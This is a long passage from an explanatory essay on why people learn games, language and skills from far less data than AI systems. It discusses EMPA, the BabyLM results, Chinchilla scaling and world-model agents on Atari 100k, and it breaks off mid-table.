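Filling empty space with platform-like textures hides affordances, the actions an object allows, such as standing on it or climbing it. Players of that version could still learn that one texture was solid and look for more of it. When every platform and ladder looked different, players had to test each one separately. The decoy blocks remove a more basic cue, because people tend to head for anything that stands out from its background and nothing stands out when decoys are everywhere.

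The researchers also rotated the game so that things fell sideways, and in another version reversed the arrow keys. Each change raised the time to only about three minutes. In the 20-minute version, people could still rely on their knowledge of gravity and the controls, which hadn't changed. Many players of that version gave up before finishing, and the researchers had to more than double the pay. Players' movements became almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

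Hiding clues that an agent doesn't use should not affect its performance, and mostly it didn't. The original game was too hard for the agents of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one in the same style and an algorithm that rewards curiosity. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances made no significant difference, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of steps the agent needed. The agent's network applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the screen, which in effect builds in the assumption that things that look alike are alike.

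The results give a rough estimate of how much visual knowledge helps. People finished another small game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. Losing all the visual clues slowed people elevenfold in the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the small one, the agent would still need about 120 times as many key presses as they did. Visual knowledge would then account for about a third of the difference on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 120 still includes the benefit of other knowledge the players kept, such as how gravity and arrow keys work and the expectation that a game has a goal, so it doesn't measure the human learning algorithm alone.

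In an earlier study, by contrast, Tsividis and colleagues blurred Frostbite's birds and fish into generic shapes, and people's first-game scores barely changed (an average of 417 points, compared with 356 in the normal version). However, the water, ice and igloo were still recognisable, and Frostbite's birds don't behave like real ones, since they push the player around. Recognising an object helps only if it behaves in the game as people expect. Information about the rules helped much more. People who first read the instruction manual averaged 1,848 points, and those who watched another player for a minute and a half averaged 1,144.

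Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In a small test, Dubey and colleagues had people play a game that showed a robot and a princess. All 30 participants went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the knowledge into a machine

The reverse experiment gives a machine such knowledge and tests whether it learns as quickly as a person. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) reports this experiment with an agent called EMPA. The approach, called theory-based RL, is model-based RL in which the world model is an explicit set of rules about objects, much like the theory a player might form about how a game works.

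EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and it is told which object it controls and which ones are walls. It also has a language for describing games, and its designers assumed that every game it plays can be written in that language. A description specifies how each kind of object moves, such as by flying straight or chasing something, or whether it stands still. It also specifies what happens when two kinds of object touch, chosen from 14 possibilities such as destroying, picking up or teleporting, and how the game ends, which is always when some kind of object has run out.

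Learning a game then means finding the right description. EMPA uses Bayes' rule:

**P(θ | observations) ∝ P(observations | θ) × P(θ)**

where θ is a possible description. At the start, all descriptions are equally likely. Suppose the player touches a yellow block and the block vanishes. Every description in which touching yellow does something else becomes very improbable, so one collision is nearly enough to settle that rule. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, which sounds hopeless, but singling out one of them takes only about 125 bits of information. DQN has to adjust a whole network of parameters with far weaker assumptions about what they should become.

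EMPA also directs its exploration toward what it hasn't yet learned. If it has no record of two kinds of object touching, it sets that contact as a goal. After picking up a new item, it tests again what happens when it touches other objects, since a key may change what a door does.

To reach a goal, the agent uses its most probable description of the game as a simulator and searches through imagined sequences of actions. The first search covers up to 1,000 imagined states, and the limit doubles if the search keeps failing. The agent scores winning states highest, but it also gives credit for partial progress, such as one diamond fewer on the board, and for smaller steps, such as moving closer to the next diamond. It discards imagined states that contain nothing new. If the real game differs from the prediction in a way that matters, the agent plans again.

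The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 small games, each with four to six levels. People saw only coloured blocks, and the colours varied from person to person, so they couldn't guess an object's role from its looks. Learning efficiency was defined as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

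In a game called Zelda, for example, people and EMPA learned to fetch a key and reach the exit past moving monsters within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million steps. The researchers say the comparison was not meant to be fair. Most people finished a game within 1,000 steps, and at that stage agents like double DQN are still acting almost at random.

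Like the ARC-AGI-3 test, this comparison counts actions but not the thinking between them. People played in real time, while the game paused for EMPA to plan, and each game could take up to 24 hours of computing. EMPA shows that a machine can match human sample efficiency on these games, but the comparison doesn't measure compute efficiency.

A later model, described in *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), also searches for a game's rules, but its agent can read a message from an earlier player. The agent keeps 20 candidate sets of rules. It tests each one by replaying its own actions in simulation and checking whether the same things happen. A language model then estimates how likely a player who believed those rules would be to write the message. If the message warns against yellow blocks, the agent gives more weight to sets of rules in which yellow blocks are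 deadly.

Even without advice, the agent solved all ten of the study's games within ten lives. The median person solved nine, and double DQN did not finish any levels. Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for other people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. But one person and one run of the agent avoided green blocks completely for three rounds after being wrongly told that they were dangerous.

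### Knowledge or algorithm?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Lake and colleagues left open whether people differ from agents in their knowledge, their learning mechanisms or both. Dubey and colleagues emphasise knowledge, and note that the clues whose removal hurt people's performance most are the ones infants learn to use earliest, though evolution may have supplied some of that knowledge before birth. Tsividis and colleagues argued in 2017 that facts about particular things, such as birds and ice, matter very little. In their view, people learn quickly because they expect a world of objects, explore it deliberately, and use what they find to build a model and plan.

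Better algorithms can reduce the experience an agent needs without any new knowledge, as MEME's average saving of 63-fold shows. Exploration also matters, because even an agent with a good world model has to reach objects to learn about them. When researchers replaced EMPA's curiosity with random exploration, it failed about as many games as double DQN, even though it could still infer rules and plan with them.

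But EMPA's exploration strategy also relies on knowledge about the games. Touching everything once works because the designers made games in which a single contact between two kinds of object reveals a rule. It would work poorly in a game where objects acted at a distance, or where the same contact had different effects at different times. Asking what share of the human advantage comes from knowledge and what share from the algorithm is therefore misleading, because an efficient algorithm for a given kind of world has to include some assumptions about that world.

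*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) helps show whether a machine can learn a world model quickly from a random start. In the study, 32 people learned games of the same type inside a brain scanner, and several kinds of AI played the same games. The researchers measured how far each system's distribution of steps to a first win was from people's, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match. Double DQN scored 3.07. EfficientZero V2, an agent that learns a world model and plans with it, scored 3.22 when its warm-up training was counted. EMPA scored 0.49. On these games, learning a model from scratch brought an agent no closer to human speed than double DQN, while starting with the right language for models brought EMPA most of the way to human speed. Once EfficientZero V2 had learned a level, though, it repeated its wins in a median of 40 steps, compared with 32 for people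 and 189 for double DQN, so it had difficulty learning the rules but used them well afterwards.

EMPA gains its speed by being less general. It could not represent a magnet that destroys things without touching them, and it cannot read a screen unless someone first turns the picture into a list of objects. The 2025 model has the same limitation, since it searches for rules in the language the researchers used to write the games. DQN has so few built-in assumptions that the same program can attempt any game with a screen and a score. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

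Blüml and colleagues' results suggest that weaker assumptions can provide part of the benefit. Agents that received the screen as a set of objects generally coped better with altered Atari games than those that learned from pixels, and one type of object-based agent lost only about 20% of its performance. None adapted as well as people. IMPALA, which worked from pixels with a larger network than most of the others, also stayed above the human standard on average.

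In the cost formula, hand-built knowledge reduces n, the number of interactions, by a factor of hundreds or thousands. It adds very little computing to F, but it adds months of skilled work. It also limits T, the number of tasks that can share the expense, because the learner can handle only tasks that the built-in language can describe. That could be worthwhile for a factory with one kind of robot and one kind of job. A general-purpose learner would need a far richer language, and nobody has written one by hand.

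Pretraining may supply this knowledge without anyone having to write it down. In 2025, Colas and colleagues found that an agent built on Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, never solved more than one level of any game. Botos and colleagues tested newer models that reason step by step before each move. The closest match to people was DeepSeek V4-Pro, which scored 0.28 on the measure above, better than EMPA. These models were not specially trained on the games and had no built-in rule language. They received the positions of coloured objects as text, along with general hints about how such games work, and relied on in-context learning.

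The best model still solved 65% of the levels it attempted, compared with 75% for people. People had a minute per level, while the models had a fixed number of steps. The models were also slower than people to repeat a win, and smaller models often copied their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one.

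## Are people really a million times more efficient than large models?

DeepSeek V4-Pro learned simple games about as fast as people do, but only after pretraining on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that people take in about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference "close to a million fold".

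The million-fold figure refers only to data. On the central estimate given earlier, the largest training runs have used somewhat more than a hundred times as much computation as a human upbringing, so the gap in compute is thousands of times smaller than the gap in data.

### Redoing the division

Patel assumes that people hear or read 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to 210 million words. The hourly rate is probably high for early childhood. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, which would add up to 22 million to 216 million words over 18 years.

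| Training text | Multiple of 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| 500 trillion tokens | 2.5 million |

A ratio of a million would therefore require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, several times larger than the largest corpus reported by developers of open models. Tokens are also slightly shorter than words on average, so dividing tokens by words overstates the ratio by about a third. Cognitive scientists usually give lower estimates. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the difference at four or five orders of magnitude.

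A bigger problem is that the person and the model learn different things. A frontier model's corpus covers dozens of languages and most academic subjects, and no adult knows more than a small part of it. The ratio is based on all the text the model was trained on, but the model might need far less to match one person.

Patel's comparison for driving allows for earlier experience. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even with 16 years of life added, Patel writes, that is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. By 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software switched on. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, the division looks like this:

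| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 6.7 million | 333 million |
| Multiple of 20 hours' practice | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Multiple of 16 years awake (93,000 hours) | 70 | 3,600 |

Patel's range fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's. But mileage is only a rough proxy for training data. The cars covered much of that distance after they could already drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles that the table omits. The standard of driving differs too, since a teenager with 20 hours' practice is still a beginner, and a driverless taxi has to drive better than that.

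Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after training on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. If the person needs ten hours and the robots have had one million, the ratio is 100,000, and counting the operator's first 16 years as well cuts it to about 11. Neither figure measures efficiency, because the robots haven't reached the operator's level and nobody knows how much more data that would take. The operator also has less to learn, since someone who already knows how to fold a shirt needs to learn only the controls.

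### What the senses add

Children learn from what they see, hear and touch, and a count of words omits all of that. A rough estimate for vision starts with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres per eye. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second might add 20%. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds:

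**10^6 fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × (2 × 10^8 seconds) = 2.4 × 10^15 bits**

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. On these figures, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through their eyes as a frontier model's training text contains.

Patel counts sensory experience in tokens instead, and arrives at tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, far fewer than a model is trained on. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because visual tokens have no standard size. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second, so each would have to represent about 45,000 bits from the retina. Much of that information is repetitive, so a child who stares at a wall for a minute learns almost nothing from the roughly 700 million bits received.

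Patel's main reply is that people born blind, or who can neither see nor hear, can be as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Vision probably makes up more than 99% of sensory data, so a blind child misses nearly all of it. This is strong evidence that the quantity of visual data does not explain human learning. It is weaker evidence that the senses in general don't explain it, because blind and deafblind children still handle objects, move around and communicate with other people, and a text-only model does none of these.

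Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. But signing is language too, so a deaf child with fluent signers at home may take in about as much language as a hearing child.

### What a genome can hold

Another defence of the machines appeals to evolution. A model starts with random parameters, while a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. Perhaps pretraining is only catching up. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a pretrained network. DNA has four letters, so each base pair carries 2 bits:

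**3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 0.75 gigabytes**

Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which would be one byte per base pair. Each base pair needs only two bits, so the genome is about 750 megabytes, which strengthens the argument. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the frontier, takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome could not list the strength of each one even if it described nothing else.

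The genome could, however, hold a compact recipe for a learner, specifying how brain regions connect, how synapses change with experience, and what counts as success. Patel accepts this. On his podcast, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that evolution's more important discovery was what counts as success, which is set by the brain's loss functions. A loss function measures the error that learning tries to reduce, and the reward function does the same job in reinforcement learning. On this view, inborn responses to pain, hunger, novelty and other people steer a child towards the experiences most worth learning from. Agent57's bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations is a crude artificial version of the response to novelty, and it takes very little code.

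A small genome is therefore poor evidence that evolution contributed little. EMPA's built-in assumptions about objects and collisions, which brought it close to human learning speed, would fit in a small file. The calculation does rule out a genome that stores anything like a trained model's weights, so most of what adults know must come from their own experience. Finding a good recipe for learning by repeating evolution's search might take a lot of compute, 10^41 FLOP by the earlier estimate, but engineers who could work out the recipe from the brain would not have to repeat that search.

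### Would a brain-sized model need less data?

Larger networks generally learn more from each token. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model, and perhaps scale accounts for the rest of the difference. To answer this, Patel uses a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs. The best known comes from DeepMind researchers, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

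**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

L is the loss, here the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is error that no model could avoid. The second term is error due to a network that is too small, and the third is error due to too little data. The largest possible saving in data follows in three steps:

1. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. At the best split, a small shift either way leaves the loss unchanged, which requires a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. The size term is then b/a times the data term.
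2. The avoidable error, which is the sum of the two terms, is therefore (1 + b/a) times the data term.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size term falls to zero. The data term can grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss returns to where it was. Since that term is proportional to 1/D^b, the data can shrink by a factor of

**(1 + b/a)^(1/b)**

With Chinchilla's published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, an infinitely large network would need 8.5 times less data to reach the same loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They refitted the equation to 240 training runs reconstructed from a chart and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which reduce the factor to 7.1. Patel rounds it to about 10. Even an infinitely large network would therefore leave most of a 50,000-fold difference unexplained.

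A network only about as large as the brain would save less data. According to the same two fits, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger cuts the data needed for the same loss by a factor of 4 to 4.5. This improves sample efficiency, but training the larger model would take 4 to 5 times as much compute.

These results assume that the original model split its compute in the best way, which the corrected fit puts at around 20 tokens per parameter. Companies often train small models on far more than that, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. For a model with k times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, at the same total compute, the factor becomes

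**(1 + (b/a) × k^((a+b)/2))^(1/b)**

When k is 100, this factor is 204 with the original exponents and 163 with the corrected ones. If the comparison is with the best model of the same size instead of the same compute, the factors are 140 and 179. Size could therefore explain a roughly 200-fold difference in data for an over-trained model, but less than a tenfold difference for an optimally trained one.

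Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. By the corrected fit, a network of unlimited size could match its loss with about 90 billion tokens, which is still 450 times Patel's 200 million words. Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model would be at the optimal ratio if it had been trained on 100 trillion tokens, so the smaller factor applies to it.

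A shortage of parameters may also be part of the reason self-driving cars need more miles of practice than people do. The network that steers has to fit inside the car, and Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses.

All of these factors rely on extrapolating well beyond the evidence. The DeepMind runs covered models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that takes in 200 million words gets 0.000002 words per synapse. The five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, did much worse than the equation predicts, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit. The equation is thus least reliable for huge networks with little data, and the comparison with people applies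 it to such a network. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes how different curves can fit the same runs and notes that the standard procedure's starting values are rules of thumb.

In those five runs, at least, oversized networks did worse than the equation predicts. This supports Patel's claim that scaling up present models won't give them human sample efficiency. But it isn't evidence about other kinds of network, whose curves could have quite different constants.

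### Children and models on the same number of words

A fairer comparison gives a model about as much language as a child hears. Research papers from 2025 and 2026 report more mixed results for such models than news coverage in August 2026, which suggested that they fail completely. In Wilkins (2026), *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank says that toddlers produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator".

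The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. One of its tests checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained on thousands of times as much text. Most of a large model's training text therefore seems unnecessary for learning this kind of grammar. The entries fell short of both Llama and people on tests of language understanding. They also had too little data for reliable in-context learning, because the mechanism behind it appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

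The same split between grammar and meaning appears with even less data. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on transcripts from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50%, GPT-2 averaged 55% when trained on one family's transcripts and scored 67% when trained on all 20 families' transcripts. Its score on basic world knowledge stayed at 50%. The combined transcripts came to 2.8 million tokens, much less than a three-year-old has heard.

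In 2023 Frank suggested that children's advantage might come from the concepts they already have, from their senses, or from social interaction. Attempts to add sensory input or social interaction to models have helped little so far. The 2025 BabyLM track for models that combine text and images had only one entry, which scored below the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may have held models back. Entries that learned from a larger teacher model's feedback generally did worse than those simply trained on text.

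Learning from captioned pictures is also very different from how children learn. Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*, a summary of a 2025 theory of language acquisition, stresses that children create their own chances to learn by pointing and crawling. Video from a child's viewpoint is somewhat closer to a child's experience. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a model that learned to link some words to objects from 61 hours of one child's head-camera recordings, though researchers have since questioned how robust that learning was.

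Frank's 2026 paper identifies a difference in how learning changes over time. It uses vocabulary checklists that parents filled in repeatedly for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age:

**odds ∝ age^κ**

If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At κ = 11, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 2,000, whereas it would only double them if the child learned at a constant rate. Later experience must count far more than earlier experience, perhaps because children process speech faster and use words they know to work out new ones. Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ was about 1, so they did not learn more efficiently as training went on.

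Checklists record what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to speak rather than learning words. Frank also fitted curves to existing records and did not test what causes the acceleration. The difference is still large, and suggests that the ratio of human to machine efficiency grows as a child gets older.

In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained models that learned words about as quickly as individual children. They recorded family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 960 days for the eight children they analysed. They trained a separate network for each child, starting from random parameters and giving it that child's speech day by day. The networks learned thousands of words and, on average, reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the children.

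The network trained on the speech around one child, called Coral, learned very little from a single pass through each day's speech. It needed about 25 to 30 rounds of exposure a day, most of them replays of earlier days. This repetition keeps n in the cost formula at a child's level by raising c, the compute spent on each piece of experience.

The match is less complete than it sounds. The researchers adjusted the amount of replay and two other settings for each child, and they replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech. A word counted as learned once the network had correctly predicted its sounds 15 times, even if the network had not learned its meaning. The experiment shows that a child's surroundings contain enough speech to learn word forms from, but it did not test the understanding that the BabyLM entries lacked.

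### The data for one more skill

Patel has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on how we count what people learn in childhood. Suppose pretraining is equivalent to evolution, sensory experience and school combined. Then a pretrained model, like an educated adult, should need little training to learn a new skill. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, but AI companies, Patel writes, hire hundreds of experts for each skill. The experts write sample solutions and grading rules and explain their reasoning. The data suppliers Mercor and Surge have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft realistic company filings. Such suppliers earn billions of dollars a year.

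The earlier objections don't refute this, because both learners start with broad knowledge. Frank's results support the same conclusion, though they come from small models trained on speech to children. But Patel's evidence shows what companies buy, which may be more than their models need. A company selling to millions of customers has good reason to pay for the last few percentage points of reliability. Also, skills that a model picks up through in-context learning, which is a fairer comparison with the programmer, never appear in job advertisements.

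Teaching a model with a lot of data can also be cheap per customer, as Patel acknowledges. If teaching a skill takes 300 experts paid $100,000 each, the wages come to $30 million, or 3 cents a session over a billion sessions. But $30 million would be prohibitive for a skill that only one firm needs, such as using its in-house software. A person who learns that skill on the job in a few weeks is far cheaper.

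## Can planning and imagined practice replace real experience?

A learner with little real experience can learn more from it by planning in a learned model of the task, practising inside that model, or replaying old experience many times. Each method cuts the number of interactions in the cost formula but increases the computing needed for each one.

Researchers usually compare such methods on a test called Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. The agent starts every game with random parameters. Each step repeats one action for four frames, so at 60 frames a second the agent gets 111 minutes of play per game, about as long as DeepMind's professional tester practised. In the human-normalised scores below, the tester's level is 1 instead of 100%. The test is easier than the 57-game set that Agent57 mastered, because it excludes games that need advanced exploration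 or memory, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*.

### Searching ahead in a learned model

EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first agent to beat the tester on both the mean and the median of this test. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. It works like this:

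1. One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, the state.
2. Another predicts the next state and the reward for any action.
3. Two more suggest promising actions and estimate how much reward is still to come.
4. Before each move, the agent builds a tree of imagined futures. It tries an action in the model, then another from the predicted state, and spends more of its search on branches that look good. It then plays the move that the search favours.
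5. Training shifts the suggested actions towards the ones the search chose, so the next search starts from better guesses.
6. The agent also takes old screens from memory and searches them again with its improved networks. A moment from the first minutes of play can then teach something the agent was too weak to work out at the time.

With two hours of play, MuZero reached a median of 0.23. Its model learns from rewards, value estimates and chosen moves, which provide little information when points are rare. EfficientZero also trains its model so that the predicted state matches the state computed from the real next screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, even when the score doesn't change. Without this addition, EfficientZero's median falls from 1.09 to 0.34 and its mean from 1.94 to 0.88.

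EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the exact moment each reward arrives, which is harder to predict and matters less to the search. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, made the search cheaper. On Atari, their agent samples eight actions per decision and imagines only 16 moves in total, dropping weaker candidates as it goes. It also uses the search to revise its estimate of how good an old situation was:

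**value = average over imagined paths of (predicted rewards + γ^H × estimated value of the final state)**

Here H is the length of the path and γ again makes later rewards count for less. The revision helps because the imagined rewards come from the current policy, while those in an old recording came from a weaker one. The agent starts using this formula only after 40,000 updates, since an untrained model would give bad estimates. Without the formula, its score on the game Asterix falls from 61,810 to 26,023.

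### What the average hides

Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The scores in their table give 2.68 and 1.23 instead, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Both pairs are well above human level, but the agent beat the human tester on only 15 of the 26 games.

| Game | Tester | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
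| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Qbert | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean is misleading because scores have no upper limit, while an agent that learns nothing still scores about 0, only one point below the tester. The five best games account for two-thirds of the total, and the other 21 average 1.08. The median avoids this problem but doesn't show how badly the agent does on its worst games.

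Most of the wins are in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. The losses include mazes such as Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, and games where the player must do many things right before earning any points. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a whole road of traffic to earn its first point. A world model learned from play doesn't include rewards the agent has never received, so the search has no reward to plan toward. Planning agents can still play Freeway, since the original EfficientZero scored 21.8, even though this one scored zero. Agent57's bonus for unfamiliar situations addresses this problem directly, and people can use their prior knowledge instead.

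This also helps explain why Botos and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2 came no closer than double DQN to matching how quickly humans first win an unfamiliar game.

### Practising inside the model

The Dreamer agents use a world model differently. They act in the real game without searching, and do their imagining in training:

1. The agent plays for a while and stores what happens.
2. It trains a world model on the recordings to predict what it will see and what reward it will get.
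3. It picks moments from the recordings and, starting from each, lets its policy act inside the model for 15 imagined steps.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow after those steps. The policy shifts towards actions that led to better imagined totals.
5. The agent returns to the real game with the new policy and collects more recordings.

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that imagined practice is attractive because all the trial and error happens inside the model, without real-world interaction. On Atari 100k, Wang and colleagues list the 2023 version of DreamerV3 with a mean score of 1.12 and a median of 0.49.

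DreamerV3 is better known for Minecraft, a building game set in a huge, randomly generated world. Finding a diamond there takes a long series of tasks, including gathering wood and making better and better tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this from scratch, without recordings of human play or a series of progressively harder lessons. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced players find one in about 20 minutes, but that doesn't include the time they spent learning the game.

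Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), found diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside that model. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that used 100 times as much data. The world model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the hours included the players' keystrokes, so much of the data could be plain video.

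Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people instead of from its own experience. The recordings showed people gathering wood and making tools, so the agent didn't have to discover those steps by chance, as DreamerV3 had to. Dreamer 4 also needed much more computing power. The model has 2 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips. One day on 256 of them would be 6,144 chip-hours.

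### Replaying more, without planning

Some of the benefit of imagined practice comes from the extra updates alone. SimPLe, the first agent to do well on Atari 100k, learned to predict the game's video and practised inside its predictions. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow, an improved DQN with no world model, for small amounts of data, largely by making more updates per step. In Ye and colleagues' table, one such version has a higher median score than SimPLe (0.20 compared with 0.14) but a lower mean.

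The replay ratio is the number of updates per step. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. Raising the ratio a lot usually hurts performance, because the network fits its earliest experience too closely and then has trouble learning anything else.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) raised the ratio to 8 with an agent called BBF. Every 40,000 updates, BBF resets its network's last layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. This discards bad habits, and the agent relearns quickly from stored experience. After each reset, it first learns from the rewards of ten steps at a time, which is fast but inaccurate, and gradually reduces the number of steps to three. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the extra updates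 and the resets.

BBF does no planning, but it reached a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92, close to EfficientZero V2. Across 55 games, BBF with two hours of play roughly matched DQN with far longer training. Schwarzer and colleagues give DQN's training as 256 hours in one place and as 500 times BBF's data in another, which would be about 925 hours.

BBF differs less from world-model agents than it appears to. Much like EfficientZero, it learns to predict its own future internal states, and its performance drops substantially without this. But it never uses the predictions to choose a move or to practise. Learning to predict seems to help partly because it teaches the network what matters on the screen, whether or not the agent also plans.

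Recent work has mostly refined these ideas. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports the best results so far on two measures that are less sensitive to a few huge scores: the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of all runs, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below the tester's score. Its agent extends Simulus, a world-model agent whose published scores work out to a mean of 1.64 and a median of 0.98, so EfficientZero V2 may well still have the highest mean. *NASDAQ* (2026) adds predictions of what comes next to DQN's style of learning and reaches a mean of 0.93, below DreamerV3's.

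When agents train on much more data, such as 200 million frames, the advantage of world models is less clear. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that discovers its own "options", or skills that last for many steps. On a set of hard games, Wayfarer's average performance over the course of training was about as good as that of DreamerV3, a world-model agent, or better.

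### Errors that build up

Imagined practice works only while the imagined game resembles the real one, and small errors accumulate. If a model has probability ε of making a serious mistake at each step, the chance of k steps without one is

**(1 − ε)^k**

If each imagined step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that the whole sequence stays correct is 86% for 15 steps, 37% for 100 steps, and less than 1% for 512 steps. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why Dreamer uses short imagined sequences that start from real recorded moments. Wang and colleagues suspect that even 15 steps may be too many.

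*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests how good world models are by themselves. The researchers trained five world-model agents on Pong, froze each agent's finished world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. They then tested each new policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
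|---|---|---|
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |
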